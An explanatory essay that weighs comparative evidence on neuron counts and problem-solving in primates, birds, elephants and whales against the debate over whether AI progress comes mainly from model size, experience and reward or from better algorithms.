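# Does biology support the view that AI progress is driven by model size, experience and reward?

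## The claim and what it would take to support it

Animals differ greatly in how well they learn and solve problems, and people differ among themselves. Biologists look for the causes in brains, genes and upbringing. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the same facts to judge whether AI systems will keep improving as developers make them larger and train them for longer. In September 2021 Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future of AI, proposed mapping these biological differences onto three ingredients of machine learning: a model's size, the experience it learns from, and the reward function that scores its behavior. The main rival account comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that better brain algorithms, or ways of processing information, explain much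 of the difference and made larger brains worth having.

A brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons, which pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. Learning changes the strength of the synapses. In mammals, the outer layer of the brain, the cerebral cortex, handles much of perception and planning. The cerebellum, at the back, contains a very large number of tiny neurons and helps control fine movement. An artificial neural network has a roughly similar structure of simple units joined by connections. Most of its parameters, the adjustable numbers, are the strengths of those connections.

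Training sets a model's parameters. In the usual procedure, described in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024), the model starts with random parameters and repeatedly makes predictions. A loss function scores the error in each prediction, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Language models predict the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning, the system instead acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and the system learns to do more of whatever scored well.

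### The message of September 2021

Shulman was joining an argument in an online chat. Earlier on 21 September, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had asked Yudkowsky how far his expectations about AI depended on his view of human evolution. In the transcript (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that chimpanzees and humans differ primarily in brain size or neuron count. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, elephants are not generally intelligent. Shulman replied that evening, and MIRI published the exchange, Shulman and Yudkowsky (2021), on its blog on 4 December.

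One of his five points was that intelligence benefits some animals less than others. Among people, he wrote, the correlation between IQ and success at work may be 0.6 or more for a scientist but only 0.2 for simple manual labour. If it were 0.1 or 0.05 for an orca or an elephant, extra intelligence would bring that animal four to ten times less benefit. He then raised a difficulty for his own side. Elephants weigh about 40 times as much as people and orcas 60 times or more, so a given amount of brain uses a smaller share of their energy. Energy use grows more slowly than body mass (roughly as its two-thirds or three-quarters power), but an elephant still uses about 12 to 16 times as much energy as a person. The share of energy that the brain tissue uses therefore falls by more than the benefit does. On these figures, the smaller benefit does not by itself explain why elephants did not become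 more intelligent.

Shulman next pointed out that primates and birds have more neurons for a given brain mass than most other animals, which he counted as evidence of innovation in "hardware" rather than "software". He also noted that although an elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, 98% of them are in the cerebellum, and the human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's.

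His last point was about differences among people. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at about 0.3 to 0.4, after correction for errors in the tests. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Its square gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other predicts, so brain volume predicts roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in ability. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences between its members. It doesn't measure how far genes fix the trait in any one person. Shulman inferred from a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and ability that volume accounts for only a minority of the genetic influence on ability.

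To account for the remainder, Shulman suggested slightly harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed, and inherited differences in curiosity, attention, length of childhood, and motivation to follow a chain of thought. He wrote that there was "some question about how to account for the full genetic variance", but that mapping it onto model size, experience and reward functions in machine learning "looks compatible with the biological evidence". He leaned towards this view, "although it's not cleanly and conclusively shown".

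One item on his list, a mutation that disturbs the brain's wiring, fits the mapping badly because it need not change the brain's size, experience or rewards. Its counterpart in machine learning, if it has one, is a fault in the architecture or the learning algorithm, which are the factors that matter most on the rival view.

Yudkowsky later asked how independently Shulman, Christiano and their colleagues had reached these opinions. Shulman answered that he had worked on brain evolution by himself long before, and that Christiano had heard his points but had also reached some of them on his own. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. Shulman and Yudkowsky also shared a worry about the evolutionary story. Shulman said he had looked into the available explanations and "they still are not fully satisfying" without finer data on evolution over time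 and on the genetic variance that brain volume doesn't explain.

He sounded more confident on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He compared the human brain, which is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, to a bigger model, and our long childhood to more training time. He also said that changes in motivation, such as the human readiness to play and to copy others, keep more of our attention on learning. He called this picture "supported from biology and from our experience with AI", which is a stronger claim than "compatible" and draws on evidence from AI as well as biology.

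### Three claims in one argument

The biological claim is that differences in intelligence among animals and people come mainly from brain size, learning time and motivation. The AI claim is that progress in AI comes mainly from model size, training data and reward functions. The bridging claim is that if the biological claim is true, the AI claim is more likely to be true.

Shulman's 2021 sentence is directly about only one part of the biological claim, the genetic variance in ability among people, although the rest of his message discusses elephants, whales and birds. He introduced the message as relevant to whether AI would reach general intelligence by scaling, so he had the bridge from biology to AI in mind, but he did not argue for it there. He came closer in his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that if scale made human minds powerful, and the pressures that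 kept other animals' brains small do not act on neural networks, then the networks should keep getting smarter. Shulman agreed, saying that developers grow these systems in a culture full of jobs that reward thinking, and don't have to set aside resources for an immune system or for muscles to throw spears.

That reasoning removes one obstacle, the biological drawbacks of a large brain, but it does not show that artificial networks have whatever makes a large brain useful. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, accepts a good deal of the biology but rejects the conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm and says that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Both statements are consistent with an emphasis on size and experience. Yet he holds that large language models are the wrong class of algorithm and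 that no amount of scaling will take them to superintelligence. He takes the cortex as proof that a far better learning algorithm exists, and he thinks nobody has found it yet.

The inference from biology to AI is just as weak when someone uses it to support the opposite view. Suppose Yudkowsky is right that an improvement in brain algorithms, somewhere between the dinosaurs and the primates, allowed brains to benefit from growth. The day after Shulman's message, Cotra asked why the matching event in AI should still be to come. Perhaps it had already happened, with the invention of neural networks in the 1960s or of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each parameter, in the 1980s. If so, the algorithms view could be correct about animals even though AI had already reached the stage where it benefits from growth.

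In defending forecasts about language models, Shulman himself noted that the experiments behind AI scaling laws "held architecture fixed". These laws are formulas that relate a model's error to its size and data. A fair biological comparison would therefore also need brains that differ in size but share a design. Monkeys and apes come closer to this than elephants and parrots do, but no set of species meets the condition fully.

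Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two scaling hypotheses about AI. The weak one is that error on unseen data falls predictably as computation grows. The strong one is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They judge the weak version testable but uninteresting by itself, and the strong version untestable as it stands, because its proponents do not say in advance which abilities will appear or when. Someone could therefore accept every scaling law and still doubt that scale produces intelligence.

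### What corresponds to what

| In animals | In machine learning | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and synapses | Parameters | Loose: a synapse resembles a parameter more than a neuron does, and a biological neuron is not an artificial unit |
| Childhood, lifelong learning and teaching | Training data and training time | Loose: the material differs in kind and enormously in amount |
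| Drives, pleasure, pain and curiosity | Reward function | Fair for reinforcement learning, poor for models that only predict text |
| Brain wiring and the rules by which synapses change | Architecture and learning algorithm | Outside Shulman's three inputs, and central to the algorithms view |

People disagree about what to count when measuring size, even though it looks easier to measure than experience or reward. When Yudkowsky pressed him about elephants, Christiano first replied that they have few synapses compared with humans, then wondered how a theory about scale could give a strong reason to choose between synapses and neurons. Artificial neurons also do not match biological ones well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued from the premise that the two are computationally equivalent, and concluded that a ten-layer network should manage any mental task a person can do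 in a tenth of a second. A critic in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* calls this reasoning simplistic and fanciful.

Parameter counts have a similar problem within AI. Mixture-of-experts models have a huge number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them at each step, and Cotra pointed out that the amount of computation a model performs matters at least as much as its total number of parameters.

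The mismatch in experience is one of quantity. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which indicate how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. Shulman said in 2023 that, for a brain of human size, these laws would imply many millions of years of education. He concluded that animals are badly undertrained by AI standards, and that brains are more efficient than current models, whose algorithms still have room to catch up. This is a considerable admission from a proponent of the mapping, because if a brain gets so much more out of so little experience, part of the difference between brains and AI systems lies in the algorithm.

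Reward and experience are also hard to separate in animals. The motivational changes that Shulman named, more play and more copying, work largely by giving a young human more to learn from. A difference in drives between two species may therefore show up as a difference in learning, and someone who sees only the outcome cannot tell whether reward or experience caused it.

### The algorithms view and what hangs on it

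In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but that most of the differences between the two species are "almost certainly algorithmic". Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of an early hominid such as *Australopithecus* had been enough to produce a human, the change should have taken much less time than it did. He still gives size a role. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which it has to compete for with the immune system and other vital functions. When a mutation lets the brain do the same work with less tissue, the brain should shrink and save energy if extra neurons would add little thinking or extra thinking would bring little advantage. Hominid brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms increased the benefit of each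 added unit of brain, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. In 2021 he placed the important improvements further back, estimating that 95% of what separates hominids from dinosaurs in this respect was already present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

Forecasters care about the answer because the two accounts suggest different futures. If intelligence comes mainly from adding more of the known inputs, then anyone who can project spending on computers and data can roughly project what AI will be able to do. If it depends on a few discoveries, progress may look unremarkable until somebody makes one. In MIRI's summary of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, Christiano expected developers to scale up existing technology over decades with gradual and predictable effects, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive advance to come as a surprise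 and to lead very quickly to enormous power. Yudkowsky accepted that biology bears on the question, and told Cotra that if hominids had evolved by adding more of the same for predictable returns, that would fit a world in which intelligence was less dangerous.

Shulman said he would move towards Yudkowsky's side if he saw large, sudden breaks in the error curves for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The breaks would have to come from a single discovery with far more impact than the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and not from larger inputs. Byrnes expects something of this sort. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a human-level system of the right kind could train on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that getting such systems from their first impressive results to superintelligence would take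 between 0 and 30 person-years of research.

Not everyone thinks that forecasts depend on the answer. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends extrapolating from language models even to readers who are sure that AI needs a new approach. Its rule of thumb is that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. Language models were nine years old, so the rule gives even odds of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Laboratories would then apply the computing power they already own to the new approach, and progress would resume roughly where it had stopped. That last step is the weak point, because if Byrnes is right about how little computation a better algorithm needs, progress would resume at a different level and rate, and extrapolation would miss the most important change.

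### Compatible with the evidence, or supported by it

A finding is compatible with a theory if it could easily have turned up were the theory true. To support the theory over a rival, it must have been more likely under the theory than under the rival. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the finding = odds before × (probability of the finding if the mapping is true ÷ probability of the finding if the algorithms view is true)

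The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Christiano brought up the observation that brains have grown fastest in animals that were already clever, namely primates and birds. Yudkowsky answered that this is what one would predict if smartness were about algorithms, since better algorithms make a larger brain more useful. Christiano thought his own view also explained it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each view gave the observation a probability of 0.8, the ratio would be 1, and a reader who started at even odds would stay there, however striking the observation is. A finding with a probability of 0.6 under the mapping and 0.2 under the algorithms view would triple the odds and take the same reader from 50% to 75% in favour of the mapping.

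Some confident remarks are modest by this standard. Christiano insisted that the evolutionary record was more than merely consistent with his view, which "explains the data just about as well as the other hypotheses on offer". But that means the likelihood ratio between his view and its rivals is about 1, so the data should barely change anyone's starting beliefs. In the conversation with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky complained that he could make sense of the other side only by assuming a starting belief he found very strange.

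One set of measurements can also suggest a third reading. *An observation on self-play* recounts a 2024 talk in which Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass, with hominids on a steeper line than other mammals. He took the different slope as a hint that there is more than one scaling law, in nature and in machine learning, and that AI researchers have so far found only the first.

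Flexibility weakens both theories. The mapping has three inputs and several ways to measure each, so if neuron counts fail to predict ability in some animal, a defender can turn to synapses, childhood or motivation. A theory that would have fit any of ten results equally well gives each a probability of only 0.1, so it gains little support when one of them occurs. Yudkowsky had the same worry about AI, where people might redefine "size" after the fact and conclude that their theory had done well. His own view is at least as flexible, because "better algorithms" can mean almost anything until somebody names them. When Christiano asked about particular innovations in AI, Yudkowsky declined to say which ones he would count, for fear of helping others build dangerous systems.

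The two positions are also compatible. Christiano conceded that he might be conflating size with algorithmic improvements that tend to accompany it, and Yudkowsky agrees that larger brains were an advantage. Much of their disagreement is about how much each factor contributed and when in evolution the algorithmic changes came. Comparisons of overall brain size do little to settle this, because brains would have grown under both accounts.

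Genetic evidence could be more informative. Yudkowsky expects that many gene variants affecting brain circuitry spread through the hominid population while brains were expanding, and he told Cotra that he would give high priority to finding a paper that could date such variants. Finding many of them would support his view if they changed how the circuits compute, while finding few would count against it. Variants that only adjusted motivation or prolonged learning would fit Shulman's mapping equally well.

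## Neuron counts and problem-solving across species

If brain size matters for animals as parameter count does for AI models, the relevant measure is presumably the number of neurons or synapses, not brain weight. Biologists have compared brain weights since the nineteenth century, but they have good neuron counts for only a few hundred species, nearly all from the past two decades. These counts considerably changed how species compare, because one brain can have several times as many neurons as another of the same weight.

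### Counting neurons

In the older method, stereology, an anatomist cuts the brain into thin slices, counts the cells inside small frames laid over some of them, and scales the count up to the whole brain. Neurons are packed more densely in some places than in others, so the estimate depends on how many frames the anatomist counts and where they are placed.

In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published an alternative, the isotropic fractionator, which turns the brain into a liquid. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used it in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut a preserved brain into blocks and ground each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, added a dye that makes DNA glow, and counted the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope.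 From these counts and the full volume of liquid, they calculated the total number of cells. They then used an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons to find what fraction of the cells were neurons. If a block yields 100 million nuclei and 30% of them take the antibody, it contained 30 million neurons.

The method assumes that no cells are lost and that each has exactly one nucleus (*Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, 2025). The antibody fails to label a few types of neuron, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to matter and reports that the results agree with those of careful stereology. Grinding up a brain also destroys its synapses, which is a more serious limit for a comparison with AI because synapses resemble parameters more closely than neurons do.

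Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that brain mass follows a different rule in different groups of mammals. Each rule has the form

brain mass = constant × (number of neurons)^exponent

In the figures that Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed, brain weight is proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power of about 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. With ten times the neurons, a rodent brain weighs about 40 times as much (10^1.6 ≈ 40), and a primate brain only about 13 times as much (10^1.1 ≈ 13). This is because rodent neurons get bigger as their number increases, while primate neurons hardly do. A capuchin monkey's brain is lighter than a capybara's (52 g versus 76 g), but it has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex and about twice as many in its cerebellum.

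In later counts, the difference between primates and other mammals is smaller for the brain as a whole. Pooling hoofed mammals, carnivores, marsupials, rodents and others, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that brain mass scales with the number of neurons to the power of 1.29 in non-primates and 1.13 in primates. A brain with ten times the neurons therefore has about 20 times the mass in non-primates and 13 times in primates. The primate advantage is mostly in the cortex, where the exponents are 1.58 and 1.09, so ten times the neurons means about 38 times the mass in non-primates and 12 times in primates.

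In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrot and songbird brains have about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass, according to *Bird brains*. Parrots and songbirds also have more neurons in the pallium, their counterpart of the cortex, relative to the cerebellum than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

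Changes in these packing rules seem to be rare. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, 2022) assembled neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals and used a statistical model to find where on the family tree the rule shifted. They found four major shifts in over 300 million years. Two came with the first birds and the first mammals. The other two came with the monkeys and apes, and with a group of land birds that includes songbirds, parrots, hawks and owls. The monkeys and apes ended up with much the same rule as these land birds.

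Shulman cited the dense packing of neurons in primate and bird brains as a sign of hardware innovation. The closest equivalent in AI would be a cheaper chip, which lets a developer afford more parameters. This gives the mapping some support, since denser packing could explain why brains grew in primates and birds without requiring better algorithms. It doesn't rule out better algorithms, though, and dense packing is clearly not enough to make an animal clever. Hawks and owls share it with parrots and crows, but ornithologists don't rank hawks among the inventive birds.

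### Neuron counts against behavior

Researchers who study primates usually pool many laboratory tests into one score for each species or genus. The tests include following a hidden object and switching to a new choice when the old one is no longer rewarded. Deaner and colleagues pooled tests this way in 2007 and found that overall brain size predicted the score better than brain size relative to the body did. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* describes absolute brain size as strongly related to a score of this kind. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) estimates that brain sizes must differ by about a factor of two before the difference reliably shows up in primate test scores. It also cites work by Reader and colleagues, who tallied reports of tool use, social learning and similar behavior in wild primates and found a correlation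 of 0.7 with the laboratory scores, so two quite different measures of primate ability agree fairly well.

The agreement weakens outside the primates. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a 2014 study in which MacLean and colleagues gave two tests to 567 animals from 36 species. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, watched someone move it, and had to search in the new place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. But in their reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) found this link in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not in the other mammals (p = 0.71).

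Dunbar and Shultz also checked whether different tests of self-control measure the same thing, and found that hardly any of them correlate with one another across species. Each comparison covers only four to seven species, too few to detect any but a very strong correlation, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the tests measure different things. Only monkeys and apes convincingly beat chance on the moved-food test. Dunbar and Shultz suggest an architectural explanation, that the skill depends on the frontal pole, a region at the very front of the brain that other animals lack. If they are right, an important ability came from a new brain part rather than more of the old ones, which is the kind of change the algorithms view predicts.

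Birds are awkward for that explanation, because they have no such region and some of them do very well. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports performance on a par with apes from much smaller brains, and names great apes, crows and parrots as the animals that stand out for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) extends the comparison to a wider set of abilities. Even one small songbird did well on the transparent tube in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*. So brain volume fails as a general measure once birds enter the sample, although part of the fault may lie with the test. The title of a study of parrots asks the question directly: *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring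 it?*

Crows and apes are closer in neuron count than in brain size, but apes still have more neurons. A rook, a member of the crow family, has about 1.5 billion neurons in its whole brain, while a chimpanzee has 6 to 7 billion in its cortex alone. If crows match apes on problem-solving tests, either each of their neurons contributes more or the tests are too easy to tell the two apart.

The best evidence on neurons themselves comes from wild birds. Sol Rueda, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, counted neurons in 111 species and compared the counts for 99 of them with a database of more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating a new food or finding food in a new way. Their models accounted for shared ancestry, geographical range and how much scientists had studied each species. Species with more neurons innovated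 more, even after adjusting for body size. The link was clearest for the pallium, weaker for the cerebellum and weakest for the brainstem, roughly as expected if the neurons that matter are in the regions that do the thinking. Innovation fell as the number of neurons per milligram rose.

Other bird data are less clear. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between innovation rate and brain size in 144 species that people have introduced to new regions (r = −0.046), although this simple correlation does not account for shared ancestry. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that innovation correlates with brain size relative to the body but not with absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have big brains in very big bodies and show little innovation. However, people may seldom have given these birds the chance to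 innovate. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) reports innovation in the group that includes ostriches and emus.

AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, tried to compare birds and monkeys with similar numbers of neurons. It chose the squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw, which have about 3 billion neurons each, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot, which have about 1.5 billion each. It gave 104 online workers descriptions of the animals' behavior in the wild that hid, as far as possible, which were birds, and analyzed the answers of the 77 who had understood the task well enough. They rated the two animals with more neurons as more intelligent overall, and did not consistently favor either the birds or the monkeys.

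Nearly all of that difference came from tool use, where the larger-brained animals led by 3.6 to 3.7 points. No other gap in the survey exceeded 1.5. The monkeys outscored the birds on finding their way and choosing shelter, regardless of size, and no group stood out on care of the young. The tool-use gap also depends on treating an absence of reports as an absence of ability, though grey parrots use tools in captivity. Animals matched on total neurons also aren't matched on neurons in the cortex or pallium, because birds and mammals distribute them so differently. A six-person panel that tried an earlier version of the survey, with similar results, included Shulman and Christiano, so their later opinions and the panel's rankings aren't separate evidence.

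The survey supports the modest conclusion that birds and monkeys with similar numbers of neurons are not wildly unequal at solving problems. This matters because their brains look so different, since the mammalian cortex is a layered sheet while the bird pallium consists of clusters. One reading is that the layout makes little difference once there are enough neurons, which fits the analogy between neuron count and model size. But the *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) describes evidence of layers and columns in the sensory parts of the bird pallium as well. Evolution may have arrived at the same good circuit twice, in which case problem-solving could depend on that circuit.

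### Elephants and whales

Elephants have more neurons than people and whales have bigger brains, so either animal could be a counterexample to a simple theory that size determines problem-solving ability. The elephant is easier to reconcile with such a theory because 98% of its neurons are in the cerebellum. Its cortex has 5.6 billion, slightly fewer than a chimpanzee's, so the elephant is not a counterexample if cortical neurons are the right thing to count.

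Whales were a much bigger problem for the idea that neuron count predicts intelligence. Stereologists estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, the harbor porpoise about 15 billion and the pilot whale over 37 billion, compared with about 16 billion for a human. The figure usually quoted for the orca is about twice the human one. If these figures were right, either some whales would be far more intelligent than anyone has shown, or neuron count would be a poor guide to intelligence, and whales would be a striking example in favor of the algorithms view.

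In 2025 Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half of a minke whale's brain, counted the cortical neurons and doubled the count to get 3.2 billion, a quarter of the earlier figure. For a cortex of that mass, the rule for non-primates predicts 3.4 billion neurons and the rule for primates predicts 35.9 billion. The team then used the rule for whales and their hoofed relatives to estimate neuron counts for species whose brains nobody has dissolved.

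| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Cortical neurons (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | counted |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 | counted |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 | counted |
| Orca | 6,052 | 4.7 | predicted from brain mass |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | counted |
| Pilot whale | 2,818 | 3.0 | predicted from brain mass |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 | counted |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | counted |

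By these counts, an orca ranks below a chimpanzee, and a minke whale ranks about level with a baboon, whose brain weighs about an eighteenth as much.

The new count is probably closer to the truth, but the question is not settled. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the old figure to sparse sampling, since the stereologists examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons in each brain. But a small sample makes an estimate erratic, and does not obviously make it four times too high, let alone in three species. Uneven density across the cortex cannot explain the difference either, because the old estimate implies about 11,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the densest block in the new study had 4,510.

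The two methods roughly agree on the number of other cells in the whale's cortex, which suggests that neither went badly wrong in general. The antibody could still have missed many neurons, since ten billion unstained ones would be hard to notice among 133 billion other cells. But the same antibody stained 54 billion neurons in the cerebellum, about as many as expected. The strongest evidence for the new figure is that it is consistent with results from the same method in the whale's land relatives.

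The study also covers only one animal, a filter feeder, whereas orcas and pilot whales are toothed whales whose figures in the table are extrapolations. Individual species can deviate widely from the scaling rules. The raccoon has twice the expected number of neurons, and the brown bear has only a quarter of the expected number in its cortex. The primate equation predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a human, about 50% more than people actually have. An error as large as the bear's would change the orca estimate substantially, though only a larger one would restore the old figures. Dissolving an orca brain and counting its neurons would be more informative than further argument.

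### Explanations before and after the fact

Defenders of the mapping have several explanations for large-brained animals that do not seem especially clever. An explanation deserves more credit if somebody stated it before seeing the case it is supposed to explain.

Low neuron density passes that test for whales. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues used their counts from hoofed mammals to predict that the pilot whale has about 3 billion cortical neurons, many times fewer than the stereological estimates at the time. A neuron count in the minke whale eleven years later tested the rule behind that prediction and did not contradict it.

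Leaving the elephant's cerebellum out of the count is more doubtful. Biologists had long regarded the cortex as the seat of higher thought, so they had a reason to focus on cortical neurons before anyone counted the elephant's. But the usual explanation for the elephant's many cerebellar neurons, that they control its trunk, came after the count, and its proponents call it speculation. The minke whale has no trunk, yet it has 17 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, compared with about four in most mammals. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues therefore suggest that the extra neurons might process sound, but they note that echolocating bats have an ordinary ratio. There is also growing evidence that the cerebellum contributes to thinking, and in Sol Rueda and colleagues' study of birds, the number of cerebellar neurons was correlated with innovation, so leaving out all of the elephant's may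 be too convenient.

In the 1970s, decades before the neuron counts, Harry Jerison proposed that a larger body needs more neurons for sensation and movement, and that intelligence depends on the neurons left over. The counts for ostriches and turkeys fit his idea, but the minke whale's does not. Outside its cortex and cerebellum, the whale has only about 88 million neurons, no more than some much smaller relatives, and these are evidently enough to run a body of several tons.

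Shulman suggested that signal delay could explain why some large-brained animals are less intelligent than their neuron counts would predict. Signals take longer to cross a big brain with thinly spread neurons, so a primate or a bird could think faster than a whale with the same number of neurons. The physics is sound and applies to any brain. But he offered this explanation for animals whose abilities he already knew, and he didn't estimate how much a given delay should reduce intelligence. Without that estimate, delay can be used to explain almost any case where a large-brained animal is less intelligent than expected.

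Shulman offers a different kind of explanation, that selection would not favor intelligence in animals without hands because they gain less from being clever. The lack of hands also affects the evidence, since a whale that cannot pick anything up will seldom appear in a database of tool use. But the explanation is a weak account of the known cases, because an elephant's trunk is an excellent substitute for a hand, and crows and parrots manage with beaks and feet.

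Another difficulty is that neurons may differ in quality between species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite work showing that the minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched input fibers than a giraffe's, and that all of them contain a protein linked to heat production, compared with only about a third in hoofed mammals. Perhaps whale neurons use much of their energy to keep the brain warm in cold water. If so, counting them overstates what the whale can do. But if defenders of the size theory discount neurons for their quality, the theory is no longer about size alone.

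### What a correlation across species can separate

Logan, Avin and colleagues give the most thorough criticism of this line of research in *Beyond Brain Size* (2018). They list nine assumptions common in such studies, including that brain size tracks neuron number, that all brain regions grow in step and that behavior reveals ability unambiguously, and they argue that the evidence contradicts many of them. They think total size is a poor summary of a brain because selection often changes one part to suit one kind of behavior. They cite mice with the human version of the *FOXP2* gene, which learn certain tasks better though their brains are no larger. They also give an example from machine learning, where extra hardware improves a program that plays the board game Go, but a better algorithm on the same hardware may improve it more.

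They have equally strong doubts about behavior. Nobody has defined complex cognition precisely enough to say which of two tasks requires more of it, and a task that suits an animal with hands and good eyesight may be nearly meaningless for one without them. The disagreements over the transparent tube support these doubts.

Shared ancestry also causes a statistical problem. Twenty species of monkey are not twenty independent tests, because they inherited much of their brains and behavior from a common ancestor. If that ancestor happened to have both many neurons and an unrelated gift for learning, all its descendants would inherit both. Sol Rueda and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry, and they point out that an earlier comparison of primates and birds, which found that success on a reaching task rises with neuron number, had not ruled it out as an explanation. The same problem weakens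 Kverková and colleagues' result, because the four shifts count as only four events, however many species inherited them.

Even a perfect correction for ancestry would leave the main question open. Suppose that a species' ability A depends on its number of neurons N and on E, how much useful work each neuron does:

log A = a × log N + b × log E

Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms made it worthwhile to grow a bigger brain. On that view, species with more neurons should also tend to have a higher E. If log E rises by k for each unit of log N, a researcher who plots ability against log N will find a slope of a + bk. A slope of 1 could mean that neuron count accounts for the whole slope (a = 1, bk = 0) or for less than half of it (a = 0.4, bk = 0.6). Adding more species makes the estimate of the slope more precise but doesn't separate a from bk.

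The other inputs in the mapping are also confounded with size. Among the birds Sol Rueda and colleagues studied, the species with the most neurons in the pallium were also the ones whose young take longest to develop after hatching. Either the extra neurons or the extra time to learn could explain their inventiveness. This doesn't undermine Shulman's broad claim, which includes both, but the bird data cannot show that size is the part that matters.

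Some comparisons are more informative because they hold one factor constant. Crows and apes perform alike with very different numbers of neurons, which is evidence against neuron count being the only factor. In the AI Impacts survey, birds and monkeys with equal numbers of neurons but different brain layouts came out about equal, which is weak evidence against layout making a difference. Logan and colleagues recommend comparing close relatives that behave differently, since their brains share most of their design.

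Breeding experiments change brain size directly. Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies for large or small brains and soon had two lines that differed by about 15% in brain size relative to the body. According to *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons*, this kind of selection changes the number of neurons to match. The large-brained guppies learned better, but Logan and colleagues stress that the advantage nearly always depended on the test or the sex of the fish. A 15% difference is also much smaller than the twofold difference needed for primate tests to detect an effect, and selecting for a bigger brain may also change other features of the brain.

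## What changed between apes and humans in brain and genome

Logan and colleagues recommended comparing close relatives, and the most informative pair is humans and chimpanzees, whose lineages separated six to eight million years ago. If a human brain were just a chimpanzee brain with more neurons, the difference in ability would be good evidence that size matters, though a longer childhood may also contribute. If evolution also rearranged the wiring or changed how neurons learn, the difference could partly support the algorithms view.

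### The case for an enlarged primate brain

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used the rules that link brain mass to neuron number in rodents and in non-human primates to predict how many neurons a 1.5 kg brain would have under each rule. She then compared the predictions with counts from human brains.

| Neurons (billions) | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human count |
|---|---|---|---|
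| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The human brain has 92% of the neurons predicted by the primate trend and seven times the number predicted by the rodent trend. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that it also uses about as much energy as expected for its number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) reports that the volumes of grey matter (mostly cell bodies and synapses) and white matter (mostly long fibers) are as expected for the number of cortical neurons. Human ancestors therefore did not need a new way of packing neurons.

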